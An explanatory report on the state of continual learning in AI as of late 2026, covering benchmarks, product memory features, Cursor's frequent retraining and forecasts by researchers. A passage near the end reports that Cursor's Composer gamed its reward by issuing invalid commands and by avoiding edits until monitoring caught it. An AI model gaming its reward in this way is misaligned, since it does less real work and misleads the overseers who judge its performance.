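Epoch AI has changed the benchmark several times since July. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, its page documenting the changes, describes a new measure called the learning score. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its result is the better of those two. The learning score is that result minus the better result from a separate run of only two games, in which the model knows from the start that both count. This is close to the gain over a stateless baseline, although the model can still learn a little from the first game of the two-game run.

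In July, learning scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were completing two or three more. The claim that AI doesn't improve at this game with practice is therefore out of date. Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. This suggests that a model with frozen weights can learn more from practice if it is better at deciding what to write down.

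The gains may level off early. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them in September because the extra games had little effect. In an independent audit, Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this without being told.

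Epoch AI now has a better human comparison too. It recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study, and paid them to play for up to 60 hours through a text interface much like the models'. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best.

Astra's first results were even higher. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and slow travel. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model finds a single trick. But people also find such tricks through practice, so the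 ban removes some real learning from the test.

The harness can affect scores as much as practice does. It compresses a model's context when the context reaches a set length. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives) when this happened at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. Using a single setting for every model may therefore make some of them look worse at learning than they are.

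### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The harness had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve every game. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so they measure how much experience the system needs to learn something new. This is close to the efficiency that Chollet considers central to intelligence.

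Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly from one model to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that developers can't see in advance. In September 2026, it reported much higher scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, having tested the model with two harnesses and six settings for how much reasoning to do.

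| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

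OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why such features matter. The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

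Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses, so the gap shows how much its performance depended on what it could retain from one move to the next. The results at different effort settings support this. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the effort setting, perhaps because it had to redo so much of its reasoning at each turn. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

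But this is memory within a single game, which in people would be closer to working memory than to long-term storage. Neither score measures whether Astra would play better a week later, or whether what it learned in one game would help with the next. The comparison also changed preserved reasoning and compression at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Outsiders can't check what the hidden reasoning contained.

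The low scores with the standard harness don't show that the models were unable to learn the games. Two developers of agent software report similar jumps for Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA says its AVO system raised the model's score from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents says its own harness raised it from 30.16% to 99.95%. These are the developers' own figures, and their systems do more than improve memory. The Strands harness, for example, gives the model tools for running commands and working with files.

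Such tools let a model store what it learns as working software. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards, first to find routes, then for combat and to predict the guards' patrols. Once it had the route-finding program, it didn't need to remember how to find a route. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so these results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

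### Long tasks without a weight update

Models can also do a lot of work without learning much along the way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs. METR's January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1* lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

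METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure that range well. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimates are also based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for most jobs.

Epoch AI and METR have also built MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Models may work for weeks at a time, and the best had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In that time a model has to keep track of its plans, mistakes and unfinished work, so it needs good notes or a well-managed context. But it may already have all the programming skill the project requires.

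Time horizons have grown mainly because developers have released better models, and the same is true of performance in some games. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models went from barely winning this card game to winning more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting within months. The improvement came from new models rather than from one model practicing the game.

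## Memory features and retraining in deployed products

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information from one session to the next, so an assistant may well remember that an analyst wants a table first. According to the companies' documentation, the software saves this memory as text and later puts it back into the context. Some companies also train models on what users do, but each update changes one set of weights that all users share.

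### What the assistants save

OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT could add facts to a list of "saved memories" during a conversation, but it usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The list also went out of date, so a user back home might still get suggestions for dinner in Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws memories from past chats without an explicit request. A new version, which OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, also revises memories as time passes, so after July it records the planned trip as a past one.

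In 2025, Anthropic first let Claude search a user's old chats, but only when the user asked, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic then added a memory that worked without a request, first for teams and companies and then, according to a Syracuse University guide, for all users in March 2026. That version rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The newer version, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, saves separate topics during the conversation, so if a deadline changes in one chat, Claude has the new date in the next. Anthropic had moved most users to the newer version by September 2026.

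In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini could draw on past chats as well as the facts users could already save about themselves. In January 2026, Google connected Gemini to paying subscribers' data in other Google services, such as Gmail and Photos. Android Authority (2026) reports that Gemini selects the most relevant items instead of loading everything. Gemini's voice mode gained access to past chats in June, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini Live can now remember past chats, access connected apps*. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes a summary of Gemini's memories, added in November, that users can read and correct.

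Coding agents rely on plain text files. Since 2025, Claude Code has read a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex has read one called AGENTS.md. A developer might use either file to explain how to run a project's tests. Anyone with access to the project can open it and see what the agent will read.

The table compares these features. Its entries for the chat assistants come mainly from Anthropic's help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

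| Product | What it keeps | When it writes | Who can edit | How the text returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved facts and a broader summary of the user | During chats and in the background | The user, in settings or by telling ChatGPT | ChatGPT looks for relevant items when they seem likely to help |
| Claude | Short entries by topic, plus searchable old chats on paid plans | During chats | The user, in settings or by telling Claude | New chats can draw on the topics, and a search adds passages from old chats |
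| Gemini | Facts the user asks it to save, and a summary of past chats | On request, and as it learns from chats | The user, in settings | Gemini selects items relevant to the request |
| Coding agents | Instructions and notes in a file | Whenever the developer or the agent edits the file | Anyone with access to the file | The harness loads the file at the start of a session |

Users can easily correct a memory, but removing all trace of it can take several steps. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. Google says that to make Gemini forget information from a connected app, a user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions the information. ChatGPT's option to stop mentioning a subject does not delete the original source.

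Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory for 2025 and 2026. The score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The largest gain, from 52.2% to 75.1%, was in giving answers that stay correct as time passes. OpenAI chose the questions, so these figures are better evidence of improvement than of how often the memory works for an ordinary user.

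### Which items these features could remember

If testers counted built-in memory as part of the system, products with these features could pass some of the memory items in *A Definition of AGI*. The judgements below are based on how the features work, not on trials.

| Item | Could a current product pass? |
|---|---|
| A preference, such as using the Oxford comma | Yes, though not every time |
| A procedure the user taught | Yes, if the saved text includes every step |
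| The events of a 3,000-word story | Probably only by searching the original chat |
| An exact quotation | Yes, if the user had it saved or a search finds it |
| A face | No, as far as the documentation shows |

Preferences suit these products best because they are short, come up often and keep their meaning when reworded. But in OpenAI's test, ChatGPT failed to follow preferences nearly 30% of the time.

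A procedure is riskier to save because the assistant might keep only a summary, such as "user cleans data by a standard method", which would be useless a week later. The analyst could avoid this by asking the assistant to save every step. A coding agent's file works well for storing procedures.

Recalling a story or quotation requires the original words or something close to them. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything a user always wants it to keep. Claude can search the old chat itself, so it has a better chance of recalling a long story. But each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so a tester who switched off tools might exclude the search while allowing the saved topics. Claude also refuses to save some exact details, including bank account and government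 ID numbers.

The closest feature to a memory for faces is face grouping in Google Photos. Users must turn it on and mark their own face before Gemini can personalise answers with their photos. But Photos does the grouping, and Google doesn't describe any way for Gemini to learn a new face in one chat and recognise it in the next. The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude describe memories only as text.

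### Recall over long chat histories

LongMemEval is a widely used test of recall over long chat histories. Most published scores are for specialised memory systems that developers attach to a model, so they don't directly measure the memory features in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In the common version, LongMemEval-S, a system answers 500 questions, each about a separate chat history of roughly 115,000 tokens, according to *RecMem* (2026). Some questions ask for a single fact. Others require the system to combine information from several sessions, work out dates, use updated information instead of old, or say that the history doesn't contain the answer.

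*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) follows one question through a system called Archivist. The user asks how many different doctors they have visited. The correct answer is three. The evidence is spread across three of 45 sessions, one doctor appears twice, and the user also mentions a colonoscopy they were only considering. A simpler system retrieved ten sessions, none of them containing the evidence, and replied that there were no visits on record. Archivist retrieved 16 sessions, and the language model reading them answered correctly.

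The highest scores are around 95%, but not all the headline percentages are comparable. Some developers average the scores for each question type, which gives more weight to questions in small categories. Chanhnourack converted the results to numbers of correct answers.

| System | Headline figure | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Archivist, two runs | 95.8% and 95.0% | 479 and 475 |
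| Chronos | 95.6% | 478 |
| Mastra | 94.87% | 468 |
| OMEGA | 95.4% | 466 |

The developers reported these results themselves. Chanhnourack, who developed Archivist, acknowledges that he used all 500 questions while building it, so its score may not carry over to new questions. Another developer claimed 481 correct answers, but used a version of the test that supplies only the sessions containing the evidence. *MemStrata* (October 2026) reported 95% on a measure it calls source-aware accuracy, with a 27-billion-weight model running locally. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives a lower published range for memory systems, from 68% to 85%.

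Score differences of a few questions mean little. A language model grades the answers, and when Chanhnourack had it grade the same 500 answers again, three verdicts changed. Chronos's score differs from that of Archivist's better run by only one answer.

The score also depends heavily on the model that reads the retrieved text. Different models given the same text answered between 93 and 479 questions correctly, although their tools and settings also differed. When Chanhnourack kept the reading model as constant as he could, it answered 474 questions correctly with Archivist's full selection of text and 454 with a simpler selection. A strong model with basic retrieval therefore accounted for most of the score. *Memanto* (2026) similarly cites analyses suggesting that scores increasingly reflect the underlying model's reasoning as context windows grow.

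A history of 115,000 tokens fits easily into the largest context windows, and a person could read it in less than six hours at the reading speed assumed earlier. LongMemEval-S therefore shows that systems can find and combine facts from a few dozen conversations, but not that they could do so after years of daily use.

Answering a direct question is also easier than using the same information unprompted. *MemUse* (2026) tests both. In one set of 72 replies, the model had the whole earlier conversation available but recalled it correctly in only six. It ignored the conversation in 28, invented a memory in 17, and captured only the gist in most of the rest. Such an assistant might tell the analyst her preferred format when asked, then ignore it and open the next report with several paragraphs of prose. *UTILMEM* (2026) also found a consistent gap between systems' access to memories and their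 use of them in longer answers.

LongMemEval doesn't test whether an assistant can notice habits that a user hasn't mentioned, as a good colleague learns to do. *Beyond Recall* points out that every answer in the benchmark is a fact that someone stated in the conversation.

### Retraining on what users do

Users' behaviour can also change the weights, usually those of the next model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts. The analyst's correction could end up in a later training run, along with a huge number of other examples. It might make the new model slightly more likely to start reports with a table for all users, but it wouldn't give the model a memory of her.

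Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers release a new model only every few months. They work on Cursor, a code editor with some models that are retrained far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer either accepts each suggestion or carries on typing, and this response becomes training data.

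In a simplified version of the method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of success and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The method needs data from the latest version of the model, because older data reflect the behavior of earlier versions. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

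The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement would be that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

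1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. Software turns their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Cursor compared versions of the model by giving them to different users. With the retrained model, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These effects are modest and self-reported, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many retraining cycles produced them. Cursor still makes larger changes through named releases such as Composer 2.5, whose improvements it attributes to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

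Cursor's products show that a company can repeatedly update a deployed model without obvious damage. But these models learn what works for programmers in general, and every user gets the same weights. Jackson and colleagues were still exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

### Whether any assistant has weights for each user

The documentation for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini does not mention updating a model's weights for individual users. A company could in principle do this without announcing it, but the features behave like stored text. A Claude user can correct what Claude remembers about a topic and see the effect in the next conversation, which would be hard to guarantee if the fact were spread over many weights. Users can also move their memories from one company's assistant to another's, as Google's *Make the switch* explains for Gemini, but weights trained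 for one model would not work in another.

There are good reasons to keep them separate besides the loss of consistency already mentioned. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM Think that a model that kept learning would raise security issues. Text memories already make an assistant's answers vary from user to user, but when an answer goes wrong, the user can read the memories or turn them off, and support staff can try the same model without them.

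Text is also better for privacy. If a company trained shared weights on the analyst's sales figures, the model might reveal them to a competitor. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this, but the customer still couldn't find and delete one confidential figure in them.

At the 176 megabytes per user estimated earlier for a small model, separate weights for 100 million users would need 17.6 petabytes of storage. A large company could store that much, but training and checking so many versions would be harder. Cursor, by comparison, has to test only one version every five hours. Even text memory takes a lot of computation at this scale. OpenAI could offer its improved memory to free users only after reducing the computation required to about a fifth of what it had been.

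Learning after release also complicates safety testing, because the results apply to the model as it was when tested. Epoch AI warns that a system able to learn new tasks after release could gain dangerous capabilities it didn't have before. For example, testers might find that a model can't break into a well-defended network, but a copy might later learn how from months of work. The developer would have to repeat the tests as the model learned, or limit what it could learn.

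Cursor has seen Composer learn unwanted behaviour from its users' responses, though the examples are mild. Training at first ignored any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

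Keeping the weights fixed reduces the problem that Epoch AI describes but doesn't remove it. In Epoch AI's board-game test, the weights stay fixed and models keep notes. Epoch AI found no improvement with practice in July 2026, but by October, according to its updated page on the benchmark, newer models were completing more objectives after practice games. Testing a model with an empty notes file may therefore underestimate what it can do after months of use.

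Fixed weights also limit what a model can learn from use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026, Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He argues that the mistakes a model tends to make in real organisations appear only in use, and that most of that information never gets back into the model. Frequent retraining of shared weights, as at Cursor, recovers part of it, but mainly where users respond quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas it may take a year to find out whether a sales forecast was right.

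## What researchers predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Most predictions about continual learning that include a date extend beyond December 2026, and few define success. The table lists the main ones. Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas is a researcher at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo is an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed is his former student.

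| Who and when | Prediction | What would count as success | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | The same kind of learning | Open |
| Amodei, July 2025 | "Not as difficult as it seems" | Undefined | No deadline |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade | Agents that work like an employee or intern | Open until about 2035 |
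| Khoja, October 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | A public model with an AGI Score above 95% | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Agrees with Patel that it is a major bottleneck | Undefined | Holds so far |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Solved in 2026 | "In a satisfying way" | Not met, unless notes count |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | The label, plus some real progress | Partly met, by smaller companies |
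| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" within a year or two | A single model that learns on the job | Open until early 2028 |
| Sutton and Javed, 2026 | Forgetting is "totally curable" | A very large model that keeps learning | No deadline |

### Predictions for 2026

Douglas made the boldest prediction, telling Transformer that he expected continual learning to get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Read strictly, that would require a released model that keeps updating its weights as it learns from users, without losing older abilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save text instead. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, likewise reports that the models companies use don't learn continuously and need repeated guidance, like new employees. The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, but its description matches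 the large companies' documentation of their own products.

Research has come closer to continual learning than products have. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment with a new way to update a model. A model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without a training run, and its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in eight reported sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Continual learning also requires many updates, and each session started again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated.

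Predictions about notes have fared better. In February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he expected saved instructions and context to solve most of the problem, and that this would be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted more modestly that learning through notes and memory would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". Epoch AI's board-game results support the more modest prediction. By October, successors of models that had gained nothing from practice in July were improving with practice. Their gains seemed to level off after a few games, however, so the results don't show that the problem is solved.

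In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, according to a quotation on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. The large companies mostly call their features "memory", but Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, uses the term "continual learning", so Patel was right about the label if a company that small counts. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory collects feedback on how well an open model does a customer's work and automatically retrains the model on that feedback.

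### Patel's video editor

Patel also gave the clearest definition of success. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He found it hard to see how this could happen within a few years, but gave it a 50% chance by 2032 because seven years is a long time in AI, and OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years earlier.

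Kokotajlo replied that this was their only serious disagreement, and gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. He expects AI to surpass the best human programmers first and then speed up AI research, so that an advance that seems due in 2032 arrives years earlier. His date for continual learning therefore depends on another uncertain forecast, about AI programming. He also pointed out that in *AI 2027* developers reach continual learning gradually, by retraining a model every week and eventually every day. Cursor already retrains its coding model about every five hours, but the model still falls far short of Patel's editor, so frequent updates alone are a poor sign of success.

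Amodei's best-known remark on continual learning is more tentative in full than when it is quoted. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he says there is "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems, but he doesn't describe the evidence. He compares continual learning to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but was then overcome with reinforcement learning. Transformer dates the remark to August 2025, but Fortune (2025) dates the interview to 30 July.

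Amodei was more specific in a later interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It had appeared by 17 February 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. When Patel asked about the video editor, Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called a 50/50 hunch, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten years.

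On this test, Amodei gives even odds by early 2029 and Patel by 2032, so they are only about three years apart. They may have different systems in mind, though. Amodei described an AI that would read Patel's old interviews, past edits and audience comments, question his staff and then do the job. Such a system could match an experienced editor on its first day without learning anything over six months.

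Patel's own experience gives a little evidence on progress, though one user's rough scores can't establish a trend. By February 2026 he had raised his rating from five out of ten to perhaps seven for choosing clips, but he still hired people for the work.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel in February that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but he called it a very weak criterion because writing 90% of the lines is far from doing 90% of a software engineer's work. A company's claim to have solved continual learning could likewise be true only under a weak definition.

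### A decade of work, or a cure for forgetting

Karpathy's estimate of a decade was for agents that a company could employ like a worker or an intern, as Willison points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. It is often quoted as a forecast for AGI, partly because Karpathy's October 2025 interview with Patel was titled that way. Karpathy said current agents lacked several things, including continual learning, enough intelligence, good handling of images and sound, and the ability to use a computer. Continual learning could therefore arrive well before 2035 without proving him wrong.

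Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was describing a current weakness more than making a forecast. If he is right, a better memory won't be enough, because a model will still draw the wrong lessons from what it remembers. The results of Continual Learning Bench fit this view, since systems gained more from keeping information than from working out a strategy.

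Sutton and Javed think the field has started from the wrong place, and they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they set out their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are approximations that need constant correction. For the same reason, they consider training on artificial data a big mistake. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because in his view all learning is continual.

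Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter model that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which replaces a network's least useful units. But the published evidence for that method concerns loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn, in small networks, not forgetting. A cure for Oak Lab's model would have to preserve both old knowledge and the ability to learn in a network many thousands of times larger than those tested.

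### Khoja's forecast for the AGI Score

Khoja's forecast is unusual in having both probabilities and a numerical target. In their October 2025 article, Khoja and Hiscott give it as his personal estimate. The forecast rests on sorting advances in AI into three sizes:

- Business as usual is steady, incremental research and engineering.
- A standard breakthrough is an advance like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
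- A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers did. (The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models.)

Khoja and Hiscott put most of the remaining gaps in the first group because scores were already rising. On one spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. At that pace, models would match people in about ten more months. In speech, the start-up Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, which suggests those companies had given the problem low priority.

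GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that memory storage needed a new method, but doubted that it needed a paradigm shift, because the leading companies were putting resources into the problem and Amodei had described several promising ideas close to existing techniques. This part of the argument relies on the optimism of people who run AI companies. Khoja and Hiscott also sorted problems unevenly, since they expected ordinary engineering to deal with judging whether events in a video were physically possible, even though the best models barely beat chance at it.

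Even a standard breakthrough can take a long time. Patel observed in June 2025 that the training method behind reasoning models looks simple in hindsight, but that developers needed about two years after GPT-4 to make it work. Patel treats this precedent as a reason for caution, though Khoja finds hope in it.

A model can't meet Khoja's target without progress on memory. The other nine abilities add up to 90%, so a model with full marks on all of them would still need more than half of the ten points for storage. His forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will earn that many storage points by the end of 2028. But if testers counted text notes, which might earn six points, an otherwise perfect model would score 96%, and Khoja's forecast could come true without the breakthrough he thinks it requires.

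Nobody can yet tell whether the forecast is on course, because the definition's website had no scores for newer models as of August 2026. The latest frontier model as of early December was GPT 6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

Forecasts about continual learning itself are few and small. A question on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, asks *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* Traders put the chance at 40% in 2025, with very little play money at stake. The breakthrough must be a new idea that applies to general language models, and a promising paper like the one on Titans isn't enough. But the required improvement is in learning from context, so a "yes" wouldn't mean that a model could remember anything after its session ended.

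An informal survey of AI safety researchers asked whether agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven who answered put the chance below 50%, and three of them put it below 30%. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. One respondent gave 40%, but would have said 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. The difference between working prototypes and widespread use also matters for Douglas's prediction, because a laboratory could have a satisfying solution that it isn't ready to sell.

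### What insiders know, and what they sell

The best reason to take predictions from people at AI companies seriously is that they may know of unpublished results. But outsiders can't check predictions based on results they haven't seen. Amodei's "maybe some evidence", for example, could refer to a successful experiment or to a general impression.

Insiders also report failures. In September 2026, Patel spoke to John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to Zhang's Chinese report of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single customer, whether the updates use supervised fine-tuning or distillation from the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning does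 less damage but adds little new knowledge. O'Neill's account is useful because it covers much longer use than published tests of self-distillation, which had covered only three skills in a row. He leads model training at a company that sells it, so he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Commercial interests push other predictions in both directions. Anthropic benefits if investors believe its models will soon overcome their limits, while start-ups with a different approach benefit if customers believe the large companies are stuck. One such start-up, Trajectory, has raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, in a round led by Sequoia Capital, whose podcast also featured Oak Lab. Nvidia is both an investor in Trajectory and a customer.

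Many forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong. For example, scychan (2025) says in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that widely deployed continual learning agents may come "soon", and Mint calls them "only a matter of time" in *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*

Even specific standards can conflict. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expected the time between new versions of a model to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning truly solved. A company could meet that standard while serving all its customers with the same weights. Its model would be up to date on this morning's news but might still have learned nothing about how Patel likes his videos edited.
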